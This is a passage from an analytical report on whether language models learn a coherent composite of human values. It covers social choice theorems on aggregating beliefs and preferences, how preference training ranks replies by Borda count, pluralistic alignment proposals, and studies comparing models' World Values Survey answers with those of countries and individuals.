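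*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) proved that this problem is general. If the group must have a single set of probabilities and a single set of utilities and must also respect unanimity, then under weak versions of the unanimity condition the only solution is to adopt one person's preferences. Under a stronger version, there is no solution unless people have identical probabilities or identical utilities, an exception Mongin adds in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*. The proofs need technical assumptions about how varied people's preferences are, and without them other solutions sometimes exist. The later paper also finds that the problem disappears if the value of an outcome may depend freely on the circumstances, as it did in the duel, but then we can no longer tell what the group believes.

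According to Dietrich, Mongin also came to doubt that a group should respect every unanimous wish. Suppose the daughter and her father both want her to take the job, but she wants it because she expects to stay in the city, and he wants it because he expects her to fail and come home for good. They agree on the choice only because they disagree about its consequences, so their agreement is a weak reason for the group to follow it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore required a group to respect unanimity only where its members share the relevant beliefs. This weaker condition allows a group to average values and beliefs separately.

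Even then, the group's decision may depend on whether it averages its members' beliefs before or after they are updated on new information. In Dietrich's version, both gentlemen learn that the second doesn't have a better weapon. If the group averages their beliefs and then updates the average by Bayes' rule, the expected value of a duel rises to 0.08, and the group should fight. If the gentlemen update first and the group averages their new beliefs, the value is −0.19, and the group should not fight. Dietrich proves that averaging beliefs geometrically (multiplying the probabilities, taking a root, then rescaling) removes this conflict, and that under mild assumptions it is the only method that does so while respecting genuine unanimity.

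An ideal text predictor avoids this problem by updating the weight it gives each gentleman. The first gave the news a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.3, so a mixture that started with equal weights now gives three quarters of the weight to the first and one quarter to the second. The resulting probabilities are the ones Bayes' rule requires. More importantly, a mixture never has to separate beliefs from values. It keeps the first gentleman's fear of death together with his confidence that he will win, just as they occur together in what he would write.

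Mongin's result therefore bears on what developers try to make from a base model, an assistant that gives everybody the same account of the facts and applies the same values to them. Such an assistant can't always side with its users when they all agree. The result doesn't show that the base model itself is incoherent. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) follows Mongin's advice to combine opinions about the facts before combining preferences, which would suit those developers.

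### What preference training does with disagreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a step in post-training, merges many people's judgments into one scale. Raters compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score that predicts the raters' choices. The developers then adjust the assistant to produce replies with high scores.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied the effect of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data, such as who the rater was. They proved that when context is hidden, the usual method ranks replies by their Borda count, which is named after a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another reply. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between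 randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give any reply any score.

The Borda winner can differ from the majority's favourite. Suppose five raters compare three replies to the daughter. One reply tells her to take the job, another to talk to her father first, and the third to obey him.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters | take the job | talk first | obey |
| Two raters | talk first | obey | take the job |

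"Take the job" gets 60% of the raters against each of the other two replies, so its Borda count, the average of those two shares, is 0.6. "Talk first" gets 40% against "take the job" and 100% against "obey", which averages 0.7. "Obey" gets 40% against "take the job" and 0% against "talk first", which averages 0.2. The reward model therefore scores "talk first" highest, although 60% of the raters prefer "take the job".

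"Talk first" wins only because the comparisons included "obey", which no rater ranked first, though many people would consider "talk first" a good compromise. Without "obey", "take the job" would have won by 60% to 40%. Borda counts also reward dishonesty, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the three raters in the majority pretended to like "talk first" least, its count would fall to 0.4 and their favourite, "take the job", would win.

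Because the reward model gives every reply a number, its ranking can't be circular. In Condorcet's example, all three options would tie with a Borda count of exactly one half. The composite from preference training is therefore coherent in a way that the majority composite isn't, but it loses information about how strong each preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for poor students. The information matters enormously to the few who need it and mildly annoys the rest, so a reply that includes it has a higher total utility but a lower Borda count than one that leaves it out. They also prove that no method using only comparisons can recover the sum of utilities in every case, however much data it has.

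Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a remedy on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. A standard reward model trained on both sets of ratings scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers). Training on the harmlessness ratings alone lowered the figure to 4%, but that model was useless for judging helpfulness. The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each reply, which preserved the raters' disagreement instead of reducing it to a midpoint. When they ranked replies by the low end of the range, one version of the model scored the harmful reply higher for 13% of jailbreak prompts, and its accuracy about helpfulness was two percentage points lower than the standard model's.

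A larger experiment directly compared several ways of treating disagreement. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five replies to prompts about gender. They rated each reply on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same reply gave different ratings about 85% of the time.

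Ali and colleagues trained seven models on these ratings and varied whose ratings they used. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity of the models' replies by 0.035 on the study's scale. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 0.046. These effects are small, and members of the same group agreed with one another only modestly about toxicity.

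The treatment of disagreement mattered more. These are the changes in toxicity compared with a model that had no such training:

| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Use only replies on which all raters agree | −0.039 |

Requiring full agreement throws away most of the data, which probably explains part of its poor result. Data loss is less likely to explain the gap between averaging and majority voting, since both combine a reply's ratings into one. An average still shifts towards the minority's rating, which a majority vote discards. On this evidence, averaging does almost as well as keeping everyone's ratings separate, although critics of composites tend to treat it as the worst case.

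But the experiment measured toxicity, and a less toxic model does not necessarily represent its raters better. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Ali and colleagues also note that the participants came from only two countries and included too few conservatives and older people.

### What nearly everyone already shares

All the methods discussed so far keep a judgment that every contributor shares, provided someone asks about it directly. If every writer thinks it is wrong to rob a neighbour, then the average, the majority composite and every component of the mixture include that judgment, however the writers are weighted. A shared judgment can be lost when the group deduces its conclusion from other judgments, as with the employees' pay sacrifice, or when people make the same choice because of conflicting beliefs, as in the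 duel. How much is kept therefore depends partly on how much people agree.

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies to test the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting what others already possess. They found 962 passages containing a moral judgement of one of these behaviours, and 961 of the judgements were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a display of dominance.

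Most of the seven turned up in most societies and in every region of the world, though the descriptions didn't mention all seven for every society. *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the search to 256 societies by using software to count words connected with each kind of behaviour, and again found most of the seven in most societies. This method is cruder, because a word count can show that people talk about bravery but not what they think of it. Both studies depend on what anthropologists chose to write down.

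There is reason to hope that pretraining captures human values for everyday conduct. Much of morality consists of not stealing, repaying favours and looking after one's children, and a model can learn these rules from almost any collection of text. When only one rule applies to a situation, the answer hardly depends on which culture supplied the text.

The daughter's case is harder because several rules apply at once. Deference to superiors favours her father. Helping relatives might mean staying to look after him, or earning a city wage and sending money home. Her freedom to choose her own work isn't on the list, although it matters a great deal to many people who would advise her. Three societies could approve of all seven kinds of behaviour and still rank family, group and fairness in the three orders that produce Condorcet's circle. The theory itself predicts that societies will differ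 in their priorities, because different kinds of cooperation matter more in different places. This report uses "value system" to mean those priorities among values.

### Combining values on purpose

Several proposals for combining humanity's values are meant to do better than a vote. Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, described one in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). A machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further in one another's company. It would act only where these wishes agree.

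This plan uses two of List and Pettit's escape routes. Reflection is supposed to bring views closer together, so that the machine doesn't have to handle every possible combination. Where views still conflict, the machine gives up completeness. The main question is whether reflection would bring views together. If the father's belief in obedience depends on a mistake about what happens to young women in cities, more knowledge might change his mind. Otherwise, he and his daughter could keep reflecting and only understand their disagreement better. Pretraining has no step like this. It rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, including what they wrote out of ignorance or bad temper.

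Goertzel, an AI researcher, doubted that anyone could carry out such an extrapolation and preferred to stay closer to people's actual views. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), he and Pitt proposed a coherent blended volition. A blend combines the most important elements of the different views into a compact, harmonious whole, rather than averaging them, and the people concerned have to agree that it contains enough of their own view. For the daughter's family, a blend might be that she takes the job, comes home for the religious holidays, and asks her father's advice before she signs a lease.

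None of the relatives held the blended view at first, but they could all come to hold it, and the proposal depends on their doing so. A language model can draft such a compromise in seconds, but pretraining doesn't involve selecting what matters most to each side or going back to ask the people whether they accept the result.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, don't aim for a single set of values. They describe three ways for a model to keep different views apart:

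- An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable, gives all the reasonable answers to a question. It would set out the case for going and the case for staying.
- A steerably pluralistic model answers from whatever perspective someone specifies, such as that of a devout family.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population does. If 70% of that population would tell the daughter to go, so would 70% of the model's replies.

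If a model presents every reasonable answer, someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and including too many can make a fringe opinion look as well supported as a common one. Steering a model by broad labels can reduce a complicated group to a stereotype. Matching a model to a population's opinions reproduces the harmful ones in proportion, and it isn't clear which population a product with users all over the world should match.

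Pretraining already pushes a model towards the spread of answers in its training text. Sorensen and colleagues therefore expect that training on more text from a population will help a model represent that population better. They also report early evidence that the usual post-training makes models less distributionally pluralistic, meaning that their spread of answers matches a population's less closely. Still, nobody chose the people who wrote the training text as the group whose values the model should have.

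## What it takes to resemble an actual human value system

Some ways of combining people's values avoid contradiction, so premise 3 often depends on its other claim, that nobody holds the composite values. Taken literally, this is a weak objection, because hardly any two people answer a long questionnaire identically, so almost every complete set of answers belongs to one person at most. The objection matters only if a model's values differ from people's values more than people's values differ from each other, or differ in a way that people's values don't.

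### Location, structure and stability

Suppose people rate the importance of each of Schwartz's ten values. One person's ten ratings make up a profile, and a model can produce profiles too. Three tests compare them with people's:

- Location: does the profile lie where people's profiles lie?
- Structure: do its values rise and fall together as they do in people?
- Stability: is it the same profile across situations?

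A model can pass any two of these tests and fail the third. The imaginary cases below all start from a file of real survey answers.

| Case | Location | Structure | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled people, whose ten ratings each come from a different respondent | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Raised people, who are real respondents with the same large number added to every rating of power | Fail | Pass | Pass |
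| A changing person, for whom a program picks a new respondent in each conversation | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Each rating in the shuffled group is ordinary by itself, but people devoted to tradition are no more likely than anyone else to care about conformity. In the raised group, the values still go together as they do in real people, but everyone may value power more than any living person does. The ideal text predictor amounts to the changing person when each conversation starts afresh and nothing identifies the writer.

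Structure is a property of many profiles, so researchers need a range of them from a model, which they can get by, for example, asking it to write as different people. With a single profile, they can only judge how common its combination of ratings is. Suppose tradition and conformity have a correlation of 0.6, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall in step. One person is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both, and another is 1.5 above on tradition and 1.5 below on conformity. (Standard deviation is a measure of spread. On a bell curve, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) Taken one at a time, the two people's ratings are equally unusual, but the second combination is about 68 times rarer.

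The structure of human values also varies a little between societies. Strack and Dobewall re-examined an earlier conclusion, drawn from the European Social Survey, that Schwartz's circle "fits somewhat less well in less developed societies". A model whose profiles fit the circle perfectly could therefore match it more closely than many real populations do.

### The average person is unusual

If people vary on ten independent traits, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical person lies √10, or about 3.2, from the average, because squared distances add up across traits, as in Pythagoras's theorem. Two people chosen at random typically lie √20, or about 4.5, apart, because both vary, which doubles the squared distance.

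The average is thus closer to each person than people are to one another, yet almost nobody is near it. If scores follow bell curves, about one person in 20 lies within a distance of 2 from the average, and only one in 5,800 lies within a distance of 1. About 95% of people lie between 1.8 and 4.5 away. A location test therefore needs a lower limit on distance as well as an upper one, because a profile can be too close to the average to be a typical person's.

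Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, looked for an average man among 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel. He chose ten body measurements that matter for clothing and counted a measurement as average if it was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. He found that 1,055 men were of average height. Of those, 302 also had an average chest, and 143 of the 302 had an average sleeve length. Two men were average on the first nine measurements, and none were average on all ten.

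Body measurements are correlated. Tall men, for example, tend to have long arms and legs. Daniels still had 73 men after four measurements, while his totals imply that only about 22 would have remained if the measurements had been unrelated. The correlations slowed the elimination but didn't prevent it. Even one of the two men who lasted nine rounds was in the middle 40% of the population on only 62 of 100 further measurements.

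People with average values may be easier to find than people with average bodies. If two underlying traits determined all ten values, about 39% of people would lie within one standard deviation of the average on those two traits. Schwartz's circle ties the ten values together, but people also depart from it in their own ways, so their values probably vary along somewhere between two and ten independent traits.

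This weakens the complaint that nobody holds a composite set of values. The average values of a single village or large family may also match nobody's, so a mismatch is not evidence that the composite combines incompatible cultures. But it also undermines a common defence of averages, because a profile that is close to everybody may still be unlike anybody. Similarly, a uniform cut to the average on all ten measurements would not have exactly fitted any of the men Daniels examined.

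### Resembling a country and resembling a person

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. They were testing how far each country has its own value system, as critics who speak of conflicting cultures often assume. They used three sets of data, each from a different questionnaire: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and the World Values Survey in 62 countries. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that people share within a culture but that differs between cultures.

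On average, a person's country explains 2–12% of the variance in individuals' values, according to *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018). The rest is variation among people in the same country. For personality traits, country explains even less, an average of 1.8%, according to *Personality traits across countries*.

The share of variance in people's answers that country explains depends heavily on the questions. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (2025) reports an analysis of 243 questions from Wave 7 of the World Values Survey. Country explained an average of 31% of the variance in answers about sexuality and 26% for religion, but 9% for science and technology and less than 10% for the qualities children should learn at home. Comparing a model with countries on religion will therefore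 show much wider gaps between countries than comparing them on raising children.

Country averages can also exaggerate how different two populations are. In *A New Way to Look at the Data*, Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018) compared the answers of groups defined by country, religion, age, sex, education and income on 22 variables, and found an average overlap above 90%. Yemenis, for example, trusted science more than Americans did, and the difference was far too large to be chance, yet the two countries' responses overlapped by 80%.

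Still, small differences add up across questions. If two countries overlap by 90% on each of ten independent values that follow bell curves, their profiles across all ten overlap by only about 69%. So people in different countries can have recognisably different combinations of values even when no single value separates them well. Culture matters, but that doesn't mean most people in a country share one profile.

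Drawing conclusions about individuals from facts about groups alone is a mistake that social scientists call the ecological fallacy. In the following example, people in three countries rate success and helpfulness, and each country has two kinds of resident in equal numbers.

| Country | Half the residents (success, helpfulness) | The other half | Country average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |
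| Y | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Z | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Countries that rate success higher also rate helpfulness higher, with a correlation of 1. Within each country, people who rate success higher rate helpfulness lower, with a correlation of −1. Across all the residents together, the correlation is −0.2. A model that learned the pattern among countries would get individuals' trade-off between the two values backwards. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke raise a similar objection to research on values, arguing that averaging a culture's values does not accurately capture which values are compatible or in conflict for the individuals within it.

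The same fallacy can make an ordinary person look alien. Suppose a country accounts for 10% of the variance in a value, and individuals have a standard deviation of 1. Country averages then have a standard deviation of about 0.32 (√0.1), and the highest and lowest of 66 countries will typically be about 0.75 above and below the overall average. About 45% of all people fall outside that range. With ten independent values, about one person in 400 falls inside the range on all ten.

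This matters for studies that place models on a map of country averages. A model outside the cluster of countries may still have the values of an ordinary individual, perhaps someone more devoted to tradition than the average person in any country. It is also possible for a model to match Sweden's average exactly, and so resemble Sweden in one sense, but be unlike almost every Swede.

A model can also resemble a country's values without having learned anything specific to that country. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found that samples from many nations put benevolence, self-direction and universalism at the top and power, tradition and stimulation at the bottom. The rankings of 83% of samples correlated at 0.80 or higher with this shared order. A model that had learned only the shared order would therefore correlate strongly with most countries, including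 those that contributed little to its training text.

Agreement about abstract values can hide disagreement about what to do. Hanel, Maio and colleagues describe Turkish people as valuing equality as much as people elsewhere in Europe but supporting gender equality less. They asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom for situations in which particular values mattered, and the typical examples differed between countries. In a further study of 677 participants, people could usually recognise which value lay behind an example from another country, so the values meant much the same to them even though different actions came to mind.

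So two advisers could both rate family loyalty as very important, yet one could tell the daughter to stay at home and the other could tell her to send money from the city. A questionnaire about abstract values would not distinguish them. A test of whether a model resembles either adviser has to include cases as concrete as hers.

### How coherent and stable are people?

Under Premise 3, incoherence counts against a composite, which makes sense only if actual people are more coherent. The political scientist Philip Converse questioned whether they are in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using interviews with Americans from the late 1950s. He studied how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others, which he called constraint, and found much more of it among candidates for Congress than among ordinary citizens.

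Converse also compared people's answers to the same questions two or more years apart. Many had changed sides, with no clear trend in either direction. He concluded that on some issues a large part of the public had no real opinion and answered more or less at random. If so, many people's answers would fail a stability test.

Later researchers put much of the blame on the questions. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague survey items make people look less consistent than they are, and in 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder found that opinions looked far more stable when they averaged several questions on the same issue. The arithmetic shows how much this can matter. If single questions about one attitude correlate at 0.4 because each contains a lot of random error, two averages of ten such questions will correlate at

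(10 × 0.4) / (1 + 9 × 0.4) = 0.87

Averaging answers to several questions reduces measurement error only if the questions all measure the same attitude and their errors are independent. Under those conditions, apparent changes of mind are largely measurement error. The same may be true when a model gives contrary answers to two single questions.

Basic values may also connect opinions that have no obvious political link. *A Unified Theory of Value Based Reasoning and Public Opinion* tests this with two American surveys from 2011 and 2012. Self-transcendence and conservation, two of the wider groups of values on Schwartz's circle, helped predict people's opinions on economic, racial and cultural issues, civil liberties and foreign policy. People who don't think in terms of left and right can therefore still have values that connect their opinions.

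People's views can also be weakly constrained without being incoherent. Someone can want lower taxes, strict fathers and open borders without contradicting themselves, even if few politicians offer that combination. Converse's evidence mainly shows that ordinary people's views are loosely connected. He also found that their views were inconsistent over time, but measurement error explains more of that finding than of the rest. People are probably more coherent than he believed but less coherent than premise 4 needs, since it requires an emulated individual to be free of the faults of a composite.

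People can also change predictably with their surroundings. *Multicultural Minds* (2000), by Ying-yi Hong, Michael Morris, Chi-yue Chiu and Veronica Benet-Martínez, describes experiments with bicultural people, who know two cultures from the inside. Hong Kong students saw either American symbols, such as the flag, or Chinese ones, such as a dragon, and then explained why one fish in a picture was swimming ahead of the others. Those who saw Chinese symbols were more likely to mention outside pressure, such as the group chasing the fish.

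The students were randomly assigned to the symbols they saw. Hong told the Illinois News Bureau that this makes a cultural frame a more likely cause of the difference than the participants' backgrounds, which is hard to establish by comparing people from two countries. Values shifted too in other experiments, where people with long experience of American and Chinese culture endorsed individualist values more strongly after seeing American symbols. Psychologists have since failed to replicate many experiments that use other kinds of brief cues, so the size of such effects is uncertain.

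*How Cultures Move Through Minds* proposes that people switch because they can have more than one cultural system of meaning, and each system guides interpretation only to the extent that it comes readily to mind. The daughter might see her father's request as a duty during a religious holiday at home and as interference at a job fair. Someone who saw both reactions could think they came from different people.

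Cultural frame switching in bicultural people resembles conditioning, in which context changes the weights that a model gives to different writers. Whether switching makes a model less human, or just human in a different way, depends partly on what causes the switch. If a Chinese setting reliably produces one profile and an American setting another, and both profiles pass the location and structure tests, the rule that connects setting to profile is stable even though the profile isn't. Such a model has something in common with bicultural people, but the comparison doesn't apply to a model that changes its advice because someone reorders the answer options.

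The daughter carries her memories from one setting to the other, so she may feel guilty at the job fair about what she promised at home and try to reconcile the two. A model that starts a new conversation without a record of the previous one can't do this, even if it switches in the more orderly way. It may therefore resemble several monocultural people in turn more closely than one bicultural person. "Differently human" fairly describes the separate profiles, but it goes too far as a description of the whole system.

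### What evidence about a model should show

People are a better standard for models than perfect consistency, because people also vary and represent their cultures imperfectly. *Cultural Normativity Index* (Vader, 2025) measured how closely individuals match the average of their own society. It assumes that members of a culture share its beliefs and values unevenly, so living in a country doesn't automatically make someone representative of it. Researchers could score a model against a country's average in the same way and compare the result with residents' scores.

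Different claims about a model therefore need different comparisons:

| Claim | What to compare |
|---|---|
| The model resembles a country | Its distance from the country's average, and residents' distances from it |
| The model resembles a person | Its complete profile, and those of individuals, including how far they usually lie from the average |
| Its values have a human structure | Correlations across many of its profiles, and correlations among individuals in a population |
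| Its values are stable | Changes in its profile between situations, and changes in the same person's profile |

All these comparisons rely on the questionnaire measuring the same thing in a model as in a person. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing applied to models, call this construct equivalence and treat it as a fundamental concern. A test must also be reliable, meaning its results are repeatable, and valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to measure. Ye and colleagues see limited scientific value in studies that only give a model a questionnaire and report its score.

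Tests of human values may not be valid for language models. The World Values Survey describes a person who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and respondents say how much that person is like them. A program has no money or possessions, so it isn't clear what it would be comparing with that person. The questions and the theory behind them may also be in the training text, so a model could reproduce Schwartz's circle because it has learned what psychologists wrote about it. Ye and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether such tests find meaningful patterns inside a model or only sophisticated statistical mimicry.

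If the objection is right, a questionnaire score can't show that a model has human values or that its values belong to nobody, so both sides would need other evidence. Critics can't use the objection against the hope and then cite survey results in support of premise 3.

Ye and colleagues interpret a model's "values" more modestly, as patterns in its output that imply nothing about experience or feelings. If a model's questionnaire answers put self-direction above conformity, researchers can give it unpublished cases like the daughter's, varying the job, the city and the father's reasons, to see whether its advice follows the same priority. If it does, the questionnaire has predicted something about the model's judgments, which a value system is supposed to guide. If it doesn't, the score may describe only how the model fills in questionnaires.

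## Where models fall among surveyed people and countries

Researchers have been comparing language models with international surveys since 2023, and they have mostly found that the models' answers differ from the average respondent's. A model with the average of everybody's values would answer the World Values Survey like that average respondent, though few actual people are near the average.

### The Western skew

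Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic made one of the first comparisons in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). They gave a model questions from the WVS and another international survey. The model's answers were most like those of people in the United States and in some European and South American countries.

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, put the WVS questions to GPT, OpenAI's family of models, 1,000 times each and compared the answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. It was furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Among the 49 nations for which Atari and colleagues had a measure of cultural distance from the United States, the more distant a nation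 was, the less its answers resembled GPT's (a correlation of −0.70). They describe GPT's psychology as WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic).

Tao, Viberg and colleagues similarly found, in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), that five versions of GPT released between 2020 and 2024 all resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

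"Western" may be an imprecise name for the skew. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values Prevail?*, scored 64 countries and territories separately on the five WEIRD traits (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and compared them with GPT-3.5 Instruct on 47 WVS questions. The model's answers matched those of rich countries best. Western countries also matched better, but education, industrialization and democracy made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for the other traits. East Asia and Russia matched fairly well. Countries with a freer internet also matched better, which explained some, but not all, of the closer match with rich and Western countries. The researchers told the model to answer as an average person in an unnamed country, so the result partly reflects how the model portrays an average person.

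On this evidence, the composite in premise 2 is not an even average of humanity. The skew could still come from a mixture, since people in rich countries with open internet access probably wrote more of the training text.

### Advice to people in ten countries

More recent studies have found the same skew in newer models and in other kinds of answers. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's civic and moral judgments, in several languages, with responses to the WVS and the European Values Study. The model's judgments again matched responses from WEIRD countries most closely.

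*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested models' advice instead of their questionnaire answers. The study gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, including one similar to the daughter's, in which a career conflicts with the wishes of the user's parents. The prompts represented users in ten countries. Two other language models scored each of the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and the study compared these scores with each country's answers to related WVS questions, rescaled to the same range.

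On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Japan was the exception, with advice 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey answers. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models have absorbed an outdated stereotype of Japan.

A 3 from the judges may not mean the same as a 3 on a rescaled survey question, so a gap of zero has no clear meaning. Japan also had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries, so advice that varied less between countries than survey answers do would be less individualist than Japan's score even without any stereotype.

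A more basic problem is that the study may have used the wrong survey questions. It matches its marriage dilemmas to question 45, which it describes as attitudes to divorce, but in the Wave 7 questionnaire that question is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. It uses question 71 for deference to authority and question 75 for gender roles, but those are about confidence in the government and in universities. The gaps may still be sound if only the question numbers are wrong, but if the study took its data from those questions, the gaps don't measure individualism.

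### A comparison of 106 models with 95,000 people

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind the chess experiments, made a much larger comparison in *Do LLMs Have Values?*. They asked 106 models 242 questions from Wave 7, repeating each question with 625 different backgrounds. Each background combined four kinds of circumstance (economic conditions, social norms, risks to the community and social hierarchy), each at one of five levels of pressure. This came to about 150,000 queries per model.

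Zhang and colleagues had five language models classify each question by which of Schwartz's ten values it concerns, and used the majority answer. Every survey answer counted towards a score on those values, so each of about 95,000 WVS respondents became a point in ten-dimensional space. Each country was a cloud of these points. Each model also formed a cloud, because its answers varied with the background.

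The distance between two clouds depends on how far apart their centres are and how much they differ in size and shape. By this measure, the two most different countries are 0.484 apart. Most models are further than that from even their nearest country. About 92% of this gap (in squared distance) comes from the position of the model's centre.

The models' clouds were also small. Of the 21 models Zhang and colleagues examined closely, 11 had less spread than any national group. But a country's cloud represents thousands of people, while a model's cloud shows how one system's answers change with circumstances. One person who answered the survey 625 times would presumably also vary less than a whole nation.

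The scoring also hides disagreement inside a model. It uses the probability the model gives to each answer, so a model that put 60% on one answer and 40% on another would get a single intermediate score. A model that reproduced human disagreement perfectly but ignored the backgrounds would have no spread. The small clouds are therefore weak evidence about whether a model has learned a mixture.

The positions of the centres are more informative. Zhang and colleagues list the distance from the global human average for 22 models and for the centres of five human types, which they found by grouping respondents with similar values. They call a model closed-source if people normally reach it through its developer. These are some of the distances:

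| Profile | Distance from the global average |
|---|---|
| Centre of the most common human type (37.1% of people) | 0.171 |
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 |
| Human baseline | 0.527 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 |
| Centre of the rarest human type (10.5% of people) | 0.691 |
| Mean of the ten open-source models listed | 0.752 |
| Mean of the twelve closed-source models listed | 0.949 |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 |

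The printed mean for the closed models is 0.984, but the twelve listed figures average 0.949. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

The baseline of 0.527 matters more, but Zhang and colleagues call it the average human-to-human distance without defining it. It can't be the average distance between countries, since no two countries are more than 0.484 apart. It could be the average distance between two people or between a person and the global average. The second seems more likely, judging by the human types. Weighted by how many people belong to each type, the types' centres have a root-mean-square distance of 0.39 from the global average. The root-mean-square distance between two random people would be √2 times that, or about 0.55, even if everyone within a type were identical. People within a type do differ, so two random people are probably more than 0.527 apart on average.

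On one reading, the closed models are on average about 1.8 times as far from the human average as a typical person is. On the other reading, a typical person is only about 0.37 from the average, so the models would be even more unusual.

### Why an average would not be so far out

Zhang and colleagues stress that models fail to reflect human diversity. The distances they report also bear on premise 2, which they don't discuss. If training had produced an even average of all the respondents, a model's profile would be exactly at the global average. An even mixture would also be there, because it would give each answer a probability equal to the share of people who choose it. None of the 22 listed models is at the average. The closest is 0.410 away, and only one other is within 0.527.

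(The backgrounds complicate the comparison, because people answered the survey without them. But heavy pressure in the backgrounds lowered models' scores for stimulation, achievement and hedonism, so it is unlikely to explain why so many models scored high on stimulation.)

Giving some countries more weight than others can't explain the distance either. A weighted average of countries lies among them, so it can't be further from the nearest country than the two most distant countries are from each other. Most models are further than that from their nearest country.

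But the training data might give some people within a country more weight than others. If people who write a lot online have different values from their neighbours, a model that learned mostly from them would differ from the national average in the same direction for every country. The WVS deliberately samples people who write nothing, whom pretraining data can't include. A mixture of the writers' values could therefore lie well outside the range of national averages.

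A majority composite, made up of the most common answer to each question, would also be off-centre. Suppose 55% of people say their friends are very important, 35% say rather important and 10% say not very important. Zhang and colleagues score these answers as 1, 0.66 and 0.33, so the average is 0.81, while the most common answer scores 1. A model that put nearly all its probability on the most common answers could have a more emphatic profile than almost anyone.

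Newer models show some sign of doing this. Qi and colleagues chose an older model partly because GPT-4 and others tended to give extreme probabilities, which were hard to compare with the spread of human answers. The distances are therefore evidence against an average or an even mixture of respondents, but they are compatible with a composite of the most common human answers. Researchers could test for such a composite by building a profile from those answers and comparing each model's profile with it.

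### Are the models outside human diversity?

Zhang and colleagues write that the closed models are "positioned entirely beyond the human boundary", but elsewhere they place models at the edge of human values, with some overlap. Their evidence better supports the second, weaker description.

The main comparison is between models and countries. If a typical person is 0.527 from the global average, that is further than the distance between the two most different countries. Many ordinary people might therefore seem as distant from every country as the models do. The measure also makes individuals seem more distant because it counts differences in spread. A person who always gave the same answers would have no spread, so they would seem distant even from a country whose average they matched exactly.

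The paper's maps, which show models as separate clusters beside the human population, can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues drew them with UMAP, a method that flattens many dimensions into two. UMAP is designed to keep near neighbours together, and it often distorts longer distances to do so. Among five GPT models measured both ways, GPT-4o is the closest to the human centre in the original ten dimensions but the furthest from it on the map.

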